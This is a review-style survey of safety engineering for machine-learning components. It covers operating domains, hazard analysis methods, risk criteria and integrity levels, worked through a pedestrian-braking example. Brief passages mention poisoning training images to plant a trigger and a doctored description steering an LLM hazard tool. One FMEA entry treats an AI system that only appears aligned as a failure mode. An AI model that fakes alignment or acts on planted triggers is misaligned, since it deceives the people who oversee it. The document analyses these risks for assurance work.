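*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. A complete ODD would require that same specification. The paper also notes that the boundaries of an ODD do not always match boundaries in the data. For example, SMIRK's ODD includes a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge at noon but excludes a pedestrian at dusk, though the two may be equally hard to see.

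Even a complete list of attributes would leave too many combinations to check. An ODD with 16 attributes, each divided into five bands, has 5¹⁶ combinations, or about 153 billion. EASA's guidance nevertheless requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the component's ODD, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). The paper's method groups related attributes, rules out physically impossible combinations and divides the ranges according to how critical they are. In a case study of vertical collision avoidance, it reduced the space to verify by roughly 60% and kept every safety-relevant combination.

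That saving would soon disappear as an ODD grew. A 60% cut divides the number of combinations by 2.5, so a single extra attribute with three values, which multiplies the number by 3, would more than cancel it. The method also produces an explicit list of the regions that nobody has covered yet, which an assessor can question and which is probably more valuable than the saving.

Developers can also make the problem smaller by simplifying the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines the ODDs of a vertical and a horizontal component by their state variables alone, and sets the other aircraft's vertical speed to zero. This is reasonable for demonstrating a process, which was the paper's purpose, but a certification authority would also have to consider other aircraft that climb or descend.

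*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* accepts that a complete description of a complex, open environment could be intractable, and seeks an effective description of what the system must do, where and how. Testers could then concentrate on the combinations of conditions that people are likely to meet, which most ODDs do not identify. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that earlier models treat conditions as uncorrelated, apart from logical constraints, and adds probabilities for conditions and dependencies between them. For example, ice is much more common in the dark months than in summer. Such a model would supply the P(condition) in the formula for the miss rate, but somebody would still have to measure how often the detector fails in each condition.

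### Models without a natural boundary

A car always operates on some kind of road at some speed, but a general-purpose language model can both draft contracts and answer medical questions, and its developer may not know about either use. Khlaaf thinks the number of possible uses has made the risk of such models intractable to assess. She proposes assessing each intended use separately, since the same fault can have different causes and consequences in different fields. Assessors can then approve a model for one use without evaluating it for every conceivable task.

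This follows long practice in aviation, and SMIRK shows that a team can complete a safety case for a learned component if its use is narrow enough. Even then, Borg and colleagues needed 34 separate items of evidence and argument for one pedestrian on an empty road in sunshine, and they describe the resulting safety case as large. A hospital that wanted to use a general model for five tasks would need five assessments. It would also probably lack access to the training data, which it would need to complete a row like the one for the skin cancer classifier. Khlaaf's proposal therefore depends on model developers sharing information with the organisations that use their models.

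Those organisations can also set a boundary where none exists. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, proposes an ODD that covers what a system is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy could forbid it at certain hours. The safety guarantees that depend on the ODD no longer hold once the robot leaves it, so the system has to detect when this happens while it is running. The proposal makes "intended use" specific enough to enforce, but the paper argues for the design and does not report how well it works in hospitals.

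### Treating conditions as causes

An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude fog without explaining how fog affects risk. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a model trained on past data may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but safety engineers need to know how the danger changes when visibility itself gets worse or a sensor becomes less reliable. They cannot determine this from correlations alone.

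Suppose fog cuts the distance at which SMIRK detects a pedestrian from 80 metres to 20, and drivers slow from 70 to 40 km/h in fog. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so it would hit the pedestrian, but it needs only about 9 metres from 40 km/h. The accident records might therefore show few collisions in fog, but only because drivers slowed down.

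A structural causal model avoids this mistake by giving each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes. Here there would be three:

- speed = f(visibility, driver)
- detection distance = g(visibility, pedestrian's clothing)
- collision = h(speed, detection distance)

To find out what happens if the driver does not slow down, engineers replace the first equation with "speed = 70 km/h", keep the other two and recalculate. They can also use the model to write a better ODD. For example, they could set a maximum speed that falls as visibility falls, instead of banning driving in fog altogether.

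*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) extends this approach to the conditions in which a system can operate safely. Its models combine causal links with probabilities and fixed rules, in a form that software can check. Engineers are meant to use the same model to trace hazards, derive safety requirements and monitor the system in operation, and the approach is intended for any safety-critical field.

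The evidence for the method consists of worked illustrations from automated driving. These can show that engineers are able to apply it, but a fair test would involve giving one team a causal model and another a conventional ODD for the same system, then comparing the hazards they found. The method also depends on people knowing the causes. If nobody thinks of low sun, it will be missing from the causal model just as it would be from a table. For SMIRK, the equation for detection distance describes the behaviour of a neural network, so the team could not derive it from the design and would have to measure it for different fog conditions and different coats.

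## Finding the hazards

A team that forgets low sun when describing SMIRK's surroundings will probably also forget to ask how glare affects the camera. Hazard analysis techniques make such omissions less likely by giving analysts a fixed set of questions. Some begin with a part that might fail, some with the accident itself, and others with a quantity or command that could be wrong.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

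In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and consider them one at a time. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the procedure. For each part, the analysts write down how it could fail, what the effect would be, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. They score three of these answers from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores:

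Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

One row for SMIRK might cover a camera that freezes. The detector would keep processing an old image of an empty road, so SMIRK would not brake. A loose connector could cause this, and software could detect it by checking that successive images differ. Multiplying the row's scores of 10, 2 and 3 gives 60. The team deals with the rows with the highest numbers first.

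The weakness is that analysts look at one part at a time. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out that they have to imagine the interactions between parts for themselves. An FMEA of SMIRK would have a row for the pedestrian detector and another for the check that rejects unfamiliar images, but no row for the case where both work properly and interfere with each other.

### Fault trees

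A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an accident back to its causes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build one for a car that parks itself and could hit a pedestrian. The accident is the "top event". An AND gate below an event means that all the causes under it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A tree for SMIRK could begin like this:

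- collision = pedestrian in the car's path AND SMIRK fails to brake in time AND driver fails to brake in time
- SMIRK fails to brake in time = radar misses the pedestrian OR detector misses the pedestrian OR a later check rejects the detection OR the brakes fail

If the events feeding an AND gate are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities. Suppose SMIRK fails for one pedestrian in 10 and the driver for one in 100. Both would then fail for one in 1,000. But glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera may well hide the same pedestrian from the driver, so the figure could be much closer to one in 100.

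A fault tree also starts from an accident that somebody has already named, so a team that never thinks of needless braking will not draw a tree for it.

### HAZOP and its version for computer vision

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s. A team from several disciplines combines an item, a parameter and a guide word to describe a deviation, then asks whether it could happen and what it would do. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve as the item, flow as the parameter and "too much" as the guide words. The standard list has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so the paper describes HAZOP as unsuitable for vehicles without modification.

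Computer vision researchers made such a modification, called CV-HAZOP. A SMIRK analyst using it might combine "light", "intensity" and "too much" and identify the low sun that the team had forgotten. The researchers' own analysis produced a large catalogue of situations known to be difficult for vision software. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) presents it as a basis for judging how thorough a set of test images is. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) also proposes it as a measure of coverage, but warns that the number of combinations explodes when testers try to cover them systematically. The catalogue is therefore more useful for showing a team which difficult situations its images lack than for proving that the images cover every difficult situation.

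### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain that STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in complex systems full of software begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. Analysts therefore look for unsafe commands, whether or not anything has broken. The following example applies STPA to SMIRK, assuming that the carmaker has extended its permitted conditions to roads with other traffic.

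1. **Losses.** The analysts decide what nobody wants to lose. Here it is the life or health of pedestrians, of people in SMIRK's car and of people in other vehicles.
2. **Hazards.** They name the states that could lead to those losses. One is that the car is heading for a pedestrian and is too close to stop. Another is that the car slows sharply with a van close behind.
3. **Control structure.** They draw who or what commands the brakes, and on what information. The driver watches the road and can brake. SMIRK can also brake, using its radar and camera.
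4. **Unsafe control actions.** They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to SMIRK's full-power braking.
5. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | SMIRK does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path |
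| Given when it creates a hazard | SMIRK brakes for a traffic cone with a van close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | At 70 km/h, SMIRK starts braking less than 27 metres from the pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | SMIRK releases the brakes when the pedestrian is so close that the camera sees only part of the body |

One hazard is braking too late. At 70 km/h the car covers 19.4 metres a second, so it is about 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian when the four-second alarm goes off. It needs 27 metres to stop, which leaves SMIRK about 2.6 seconds, or 26 camera images, to complete its checks. If SMIRK takes one second longer, the car hits the pedestrian at about 59 km/h.

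The radar software can lose that time because it assumes that the car and the object will both keep their present speed and direction, so it doesn't predict a collision with a person standing beside the road until they step out. If they step out 20 metres ahead, the car will still hit them at about 36 km/h, even with immediate full braking. In another scenario, the detector correctly recognises a pedestrian with an umbrella, but the next check rejects the image because it looks unlike the training data. SMIRK then doesn't brake, even though every part has done what its designers intended.

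The vehicle can brake without cause when the detector mistakes a traffic cone for a person. The check for unfamiliar images finds nothing unusual, and the final check, which removes physically impossible detections, passes this one because the cone is standing on the ground. Engineers could make the first check stricter, but it would then reject more pedestrians with umbrellas, so they have to decide which hazard matters more.

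Whether missed pedestrians or needless braking is the greater hazard depends on the driver. An attentive driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing before the van arrives if SMIRK brakes at full power for a cone. Needless braking is therefore the dominant hazard in a driver assistance system, and the engineers should make the check fairly strict. In a car without a driver, nobody could make up for a missed pedestrian, so missed pedestrians would be the dominant hazard. But a driver who has seen SMIRK work well for a year may stop paying attention, so the analysts should treat the driver as a controller too, with unsafe control actions of their own.

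### How the published case compares

Borg and colleagues identified the same two hazards in a workshop with all the organisations involved, and call them "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". They rated a missed pedestrian very high in severity but also high in controllability (the chance that people can still avoid the harm), since the driver can brake. They rated ghost braking high in severity and very low in controllability. They wrote a requirement for each hazard and describe the check for unfamiliar images, which guards against ghost braking, as their project's main contribution.

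The workshop's ratings are thus consistent with the STPA pass about the driver. They are harder to reconcile with the case's conditions of use, which exclude other traffic. The case does not explain how ghost braking could kill somebody on an otherwise empty road. The workshop participants presumably had a following vehicle in mind.

The STPA pass also shows that the published requirements specify when braking should begin but not when it should end. This omission may be harmless in a simulator, but in a real car the engineers would have to decide whether SMIRK holds the brakes until the car stops, until the pedestrian has left the road or until the driver takes over.

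### Hazards without a fault

The umbrella and the sudden step into the road fall under ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazardous behaviour by a system in which nothing has broken. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, does not cover them because it deals with hazards from malfunctions.

A SOTIF analyst separates a system's weakness from the circumstance that exposes it. SMIRK's tendency to reject unfamiliar outlines is a functional insufficiency, which causes harm only under a triggering condition, such as someone opening an umbrella. Engineers can therefore improve the function or keep the system away from the condition. SOTIF also covers misuse that the developers could reasonably foresee, which would include a driver reading messages while relying on SMIRK.

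The process sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. This makes four areas:

- **Known and not hazardous:** a pedestrian crosses at noon and SMIRK stops.
- **Known and hazardous:** a person is lying in the road, and the detector was never meant to recognise them.
- **Unknown and hazardous:** nobody has thought of the situation, and SMIRK would fail in it.
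- **Unknown and not hazardous:** nobody has thought of it, but SMIRK would cope.

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. In the process Borg and colleagues describe, engineers examine the consequences and triggering conditions of each risk and modify the function if its response is unacceptable. They then verify the system against the known hazardous scenarios. During validation they search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and repeat the process for them. Finally, they estimate how likely the system is to encounter a hazardous scenario they have not found. HAZOP and STPA can help with the search but cannot provide that estimate.

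SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, so Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority in SMIRK, but a carmaker could not do the same. Khlaaf recommends "security-informed safety", in which engineers analyse threats as part of the safety assessment because an attack can cause the same harm as an accident. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists several studies that use a variant of STPA, STPA-sec, for this purpose. Attacks add new causes to the existing rows of SMIRK's table of unsafe control actions. For example, someone might wear a pattern that hides them from the detector, or tamper with the training images so that the detector ignores anyone wearing a certain jacket. Likelihood is harder to judge for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can choose the rare conditions in which SMIRK fails.

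### Does FMEA suit learned components?

Khlaaf thinks failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) belongs inside a broader assessment, and that analysts also need techniques such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Hardware engineers can base their FMEA scores on measured failure rates, but a learned component fails systematically, and looking for a failure rate will not uncover the underlying design problem. She adds that FMEA covers defects in components but leaves out failures that emerge from the whole system. She suggests that the name "software FMEA" may have misled people, since it typically refers to work on low-level programmable hardware.

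Several groups have adapted FMEA anyway. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) finds that a machine learning system fits into an FMEA "very smoothly". It scores occurrence on a scale from below 0.01% to above 5%, and reduces the causes of a wrong prediction to three: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. These causes leave out unrepresentative training data. A skin cancer classifier trained on unrepresentative images could be stable, run on sound hardware, receive a proper photograph and still miss the cancer.

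*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI-FMEA, a version that covers many more causes, including data, tools, human organisation, attacks and governance. For systems of several AI agents, it adds communication failures and emergent collective behaviour. These additions respond to Khlaaf's complaint about scope, although analysts need more than a list entry to find emergent behaviour.

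A sample entry in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) stretches the format to cover the training that is supposed to align an AI system with human goals. That training is the component, and the failure mode is that the system only appears to be aligned. The entry records a worry that somebody already had, and an extended version gives the occurrence as "low but non-zero", which is not usable information.

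The best evidence in FMEA's favour comes from Rismani and colleagues, who applied both FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators. For preparing the training data, they found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. For integrating the model into a product, they found 14 failure modes and 16 unsafe control actions.

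One failure mode was new to them. A filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove recent English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups, so the finished product would serve artists from those groups badly. FMEA found this failure, which is systematic because the filter would remove the same words every time. STPA found it too, but also revealed problems between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late for the developers to use.

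The comparison is limited because the same person led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next, and because none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. It still shows that Khlaaf's objection is too broad, since asking how each step could fail works for systematic failures as well as random ones. Her objection does hold for interactions between parts and for the occurrence scores, which have no sound basis unless somebody has measured the failures in the conditions of use.

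### STPA for learned components

Qi, Dong and colleagues reviewed 31 STPA studies of systems with machine learning and found only two that modelled the development process as well as the system's operation. They propose a version called DeepSTPA that treats developers as controllers and their design decisions as control actions, because a developer's mistake can cause an accident years later. It also covers the inside of the model, layer by layer.

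DeepSTPA was tried on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error from rewards in a simulator. Ordinary STPA can identify that the system might fail to give the right braking signal. DeepSTPA traced this failure to possible causes such as poorly chosen training settings or an incomplete reward function, which could teach the system to pursue one goal and neglect another.

They conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than ordinary STPA, but the evidence is their own rating of DeepSTPA's results as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA's as "partial". They did not count how many real hazards each method found. They also rate DeepSTPA as more costly and complex. Some of its safety requirements, such as applying data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data), are general training advice that a tester could not use to decide whether the brakes are safe. Modelling the developers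 seems well worth the effort, but the case for analysing individual layers is weaker.

STPA also works for systems built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to models that operate other software. It examines control actions such as a data scientist modifying the model, and considers what happens if the change is missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or cut short. Tetteh and colleagues apply STPA to a tool that uses language models to write hazard analyses. The hazards they identify include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

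### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Such tools are attractive because hazard analysis takes so much work. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, note that HAZOP studies still require long expert discussions and manual documentation. A language model can produce a draft in minutes, but the quality of these drafts varies widely between studies.

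In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their tool on STPA models that engineers and researchers had already built. They conclude that language models can complete STPA tasks with high accuracy and save engineers time.

Studies in which models worked alone are less encouraging. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense, and that the proposed safeguards relied heavily on procedures for people to follow. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. An earlier case study by Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), which included an automatic emergency brake, found that ChatGPT was inadequate without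 human intervention but might outperform human experts with a carefully designed procedure.

The largest test is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects, all concerning a car that accelerates or drives off when it should not. Nine language models read a description of each situation in a test set of 1,000, then had to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk and rate the risk. Certified engineers wrote the reference answers, and another language model marked the nine models' descriptions against them. Its marks agreed closely with those of engineers on a sample of 180.

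Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible accounts of hazards. The models were nearly perfect at identifying who was at risk but did badly at describing how the event would unfold, with a best score of 0.20 out of 1. In one case, the engineers described a car driving off unexpectedly on a downhill road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model put the car on a "straight urban road" and left out the distance and the slope. Without the slope, its account is of limited use to someone designing the brakes.

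The models' risk ratings were also poor. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for assigning integrity levels, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules scored 0.171, beating five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models had particular trouble judging whether a driver could still prevent the accident. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian 33 metres ahead. One model rated the situation as barely controllable, while the engineers thought most drivers would prevent an accident.

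Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. They rated 41.0% of the cases that needed an integrity level as needing none, up from 14.9% without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested only one type of malfunction, and later models may do better, but this result is a good reason not to take a detailed explanation as evidence that the rating is right.

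Tetteh and colleagues list typical faults of these tools, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their own tool checks for such faults automatically. It also creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, so the model cannot skip one. With models from five vendors, it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model itself lists the controllers, so if it omits the driver, the tool creates no slots for the driver.

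A reviewer could catch that omission, unless the draft has already shaped what the reviewer looks for. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this influence is the main danger. Engineers who start from an AI draft tend to adopt its categories, spend their time checking what it contains and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis. According to Siddique, these effects multiply and do far more damage than adding them up would suggest. Multiplication alone would not have that result. Three effects that each reduce an analyst's ability by a fifth would together reduce it by 49%, which is less than the 60% from adding them. The total could exceed the sum only if the effects also make one another worse, as Siddique expects time pressure to do.

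Siddique's remedy is to change the order of work. Analysts and the model can work separately and then combine their lists. If an analyst finds 70% of the hazards, the model finds 50% and their omissions are unrelated, the combined list contains 1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 85% of the hazards. Alternatively, the analysts can finish their analysis and then ask the model what they have missed. Siddique derived these arrangements from theory and earlier research on automation and did not test them on safety engineers, but they are easy to adopt. For example, SMIRK's analysts could complete their table of unsafe control actions before they open the model's version, and then examine every row that appears in only one of the two.

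## Deciding how much risk is tolerable and how much rigour is required

SMIRK's analysts have listed ways the car could hurt someone. No design will remove all of them, so the carmaker has to decide how much risk people should accept and how rigorously to build the parts that control the risk that is not acceptable.

### Criteria for tolerable risk

In TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC (2024) names four criteria that apply to any technology:

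- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British law. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the safety it buys. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds rough limits for the public: a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.
- **GAMAB** (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") comes from French railways. A new system may not carry more total risk than a comparable existing one.
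- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** comes from German railway engineering. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, older children, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anybody's risk.
- **Positive risk balance** comes from the debate about automated driving. The automated system must cause less harm overall than human drivers do.

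The four criteria can give different results for the same car. Suppose drivers in a region of a million people kill 20 pedestrians a year. With SMIRK in every car, 12 pedestrians die, but needless braking kills three people in the vehicles behind. Total deaths fall from 20 to 15, so the risk balance is positive. But if an older radar-only brake would have reduced the total to 14, SMIRK fails GAMAB.

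Spread over a million people, the three new deaths add 3 in a million to each person's risk, well within the MEM limit. If all three deaths are among the 100,000 people who follow these cars every day, the added risk for that group is 3 in 100,000, three times the limit. Whatever the totals are, ALARP also requires the carmaker to fit cheap flashing brake lights if they would prevent one of the three deaths.

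GAMAB and positive risk balance add everyone's risk together, so a gain for pedestrians can outweigh the deaths of van drivers who never chose to drive behind a vehicle fitted with SMIRK. MEM protects each individual but doesn't count the eight pedestrians saved. Under ALARP, the company pays to reduce risk up to a point that it usually calculates itself, and the people exposed bear the remaining risk. Khlaaf adopts ALARP but doesn't discuss who does the calculation.

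### The military risk matrix

An engineer cannot build a brake from any of these criteria. Safety standards therefore grade each hazard and attach duties to the grade. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, uses a matrix of severity and probability:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
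| 2: critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A death or a loss of $10 million counts as catastrophic, so both of SMIRK's hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly, belong in the first row. If the analysts think a fatal rear-end collision is remote, the risk is Serious. If they think it is occasional, one column to the left, the risk is High. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

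Under the standard, a catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium unless the designers eliminate it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination. The standard also ranks remedies from most to least effective: a design without the hazard, design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. The flashing brake lights are a warning device, fourth of the five, so the carmaker should first look for a way to make the braking less dangerous.

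The probability levels have separate definitions for a single item and for a whole fleet. This matters for a product like SMIRK because an accident that is unlikely in the life of one car may happen every month among a million cars.

### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508 expresses the demand on a safety function as a maximum failure rate. The bands depend on whether the function acts rarely, like a shutdown valve, or more or less constantly:

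| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Acts rarely: chance of failing when needed | Acts often or constantly: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose hydrogen leaks into an enclosed plant room once every five years, an unchecked leak would kill somebody, and the operator will tolerate one such death in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most this often:

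(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 5) = 0.0005, or 1 leak in 2,000

That requires SIL 3. If leaks happened only once in 50 years, the tolerable probability of failure on demand would be 1 in 200, and SIL 2 would be enough.

SMIRK's published targets are much looser than these bands. Borg and colleagues allow the detector a false positive in 0.1% of images. If the radar picks up a harmless object on a collision course for two seconds in each hour of driving, the detector examines 20 images and may produce up to 0.02 false detections an hour. The loosest SIL 1 limit is 0.00001 an hour, so the later checks would have to stop 1,999 of every 2,000 false detections to meet it.

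### Integrity levels in cars

ISO 26262 rates three things, two of which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) sets out in detail:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). E2 means less than 1% of driving time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%.
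- **Controllability** is whether people could still avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

The standard provides a table for finding the result, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 7 means automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the most demanding. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

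Borg and colleagues rated severity and controllability in words, and gave neither an exposure rating nor an ASIL. The numbers below are therefore one possible reading, for a SMIRK that drives in traffic:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, attentive driver | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Quality management |
| Missed pedestrian, inattentive driver | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
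| Needless braking, vehicle close behind for 5% of driving time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Needless braking, vehicle close behind for 15% of driving time | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Changing one assumption about the driver raises the rating for a missed pedestrian from no special safety requirements to ASIL B. The rating for unwanted braking depends on how closely drivers follow one another, which the carmaker can measure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* also rates some kinds of unwanted braking ASIL C and others ASIL D.

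The controllability rating deserves the most suspicion because it depends on how people react within a second or two. ISO/IEC warns that human supervision can even add risk, and gives the example of a driver who doesn't know the road is icy and takes over because the automated car seems too cautious.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how the grade guides development. Analysts attach it to a safety goal, such as "SMIRK shall not brake without cause", and every requirement derived from that goal inherits it. For each grade, the standard marks development methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither.

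Designers may replace one high-grade element with two lower-grade ones, for example two at ASIL B instead of one at ASIL D, if the two are sufficiently independent. SMIRK's detector and its check for unfamiliar images would be poor candidates because they use the same camera image and were trained on the same data, so low sun could cause errors in both.

Strictly, an ASIL covers only malfunctions. When a detector that is working as designed mistakes a cone for a person, ISO 21448 applies instead. That standard has no integrity levels, so the carmaker would have to go back to a criterion such as positive risk balance and justify its own limit.

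### When nobody can measure the likelihood

A detector's failures are systematic, so analysts cannot estimate their probability by counting them, as a manufacturer can with switches that wear out. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by leaving the probability of failure out of its risk rating. Analysts assume that the malfunction happens, and the exposure rating describes the traffic situation.

*MIL-STD-882E* is more explicit. It states that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine, and that historical data cannot supply it. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. Combined with severity, this gives a criticality index, which fixes the minimum work the developers must do. For software that could contribute to a death, the result is:

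| The software's role | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to detect the problem and step in | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| Acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| Needs someone or something else to complete its commands, with redundant safeguards for each hazard | 2 | The same, without the code |
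| Informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | None |

SMIRK's braking gets index 1 for both hazards. The driver can step in when SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but this does not lower the index for a fatal hazard.

The developers can analyse the code around the detector, but they would learn almost nothing from reading its weights. A strict assessor would probably call the code analysis incomplete. If so, the standard requires the team to record the software's contribution as a High risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment for accepting that risk. Paying would not produce the missing analysis here, so somebody would have to explicitly accept a High risk. This seems to describe SMIRK's position more fairly than any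 guess at a probability would.

MIL-STD-882E gives less guidance on what to do about a risk once it has been rated. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds little in the standard on specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes applying ISO 26262 in military projects. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and outlined plans for a revision.

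Khlaaf recommends *MIL-STD-882E* as a basis for assessing AI. Her Hazard Risk Index uses the standard's severity and probability grades but not its software categories. It therefore depends on estimates of likelihood, which the standard abandons for software and her paper leaves to future work. Her table also lists codes such as 2B without labelling each one High, Serious, Medium or Low, as the standard does, so an assessor cannot tell from it which risks are undesirable.

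One of her examples shows why a likelihood needs a unit. She rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but doesn't say whether this is per response or over some period. If she means per response, a model that writes a million responses a day would produce 1,000 to 100,000 biased ones. If she means per year of service, the model would produce none in most years.

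Khlaaf argues that a tolerable level of risk is hard to set for machine learning because developers cannot quantify its novel failures as they do the failures of control equipment.

### Sorting AI by its use and its technology

TR 5469 approaches the problem by asking where the AI sits and whether engineers know how to assure it. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. The report offers an example of a classification with six usage levels:

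| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1 | Only in the development tools, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Only in the development tools, without automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
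| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, which they can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk enough. At level D, any class is acceptable under existing standards. At every other level, Class II needs an appropriate set of extra requirements, and Class III has no known solution.

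The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains why some models are easier to assure. If a model represents a scientific relationship that people understand, they can show that it meets safety requirements. That is much harder when developers use AI precisely because no scientific model exists, as with recognising a pedestrian.

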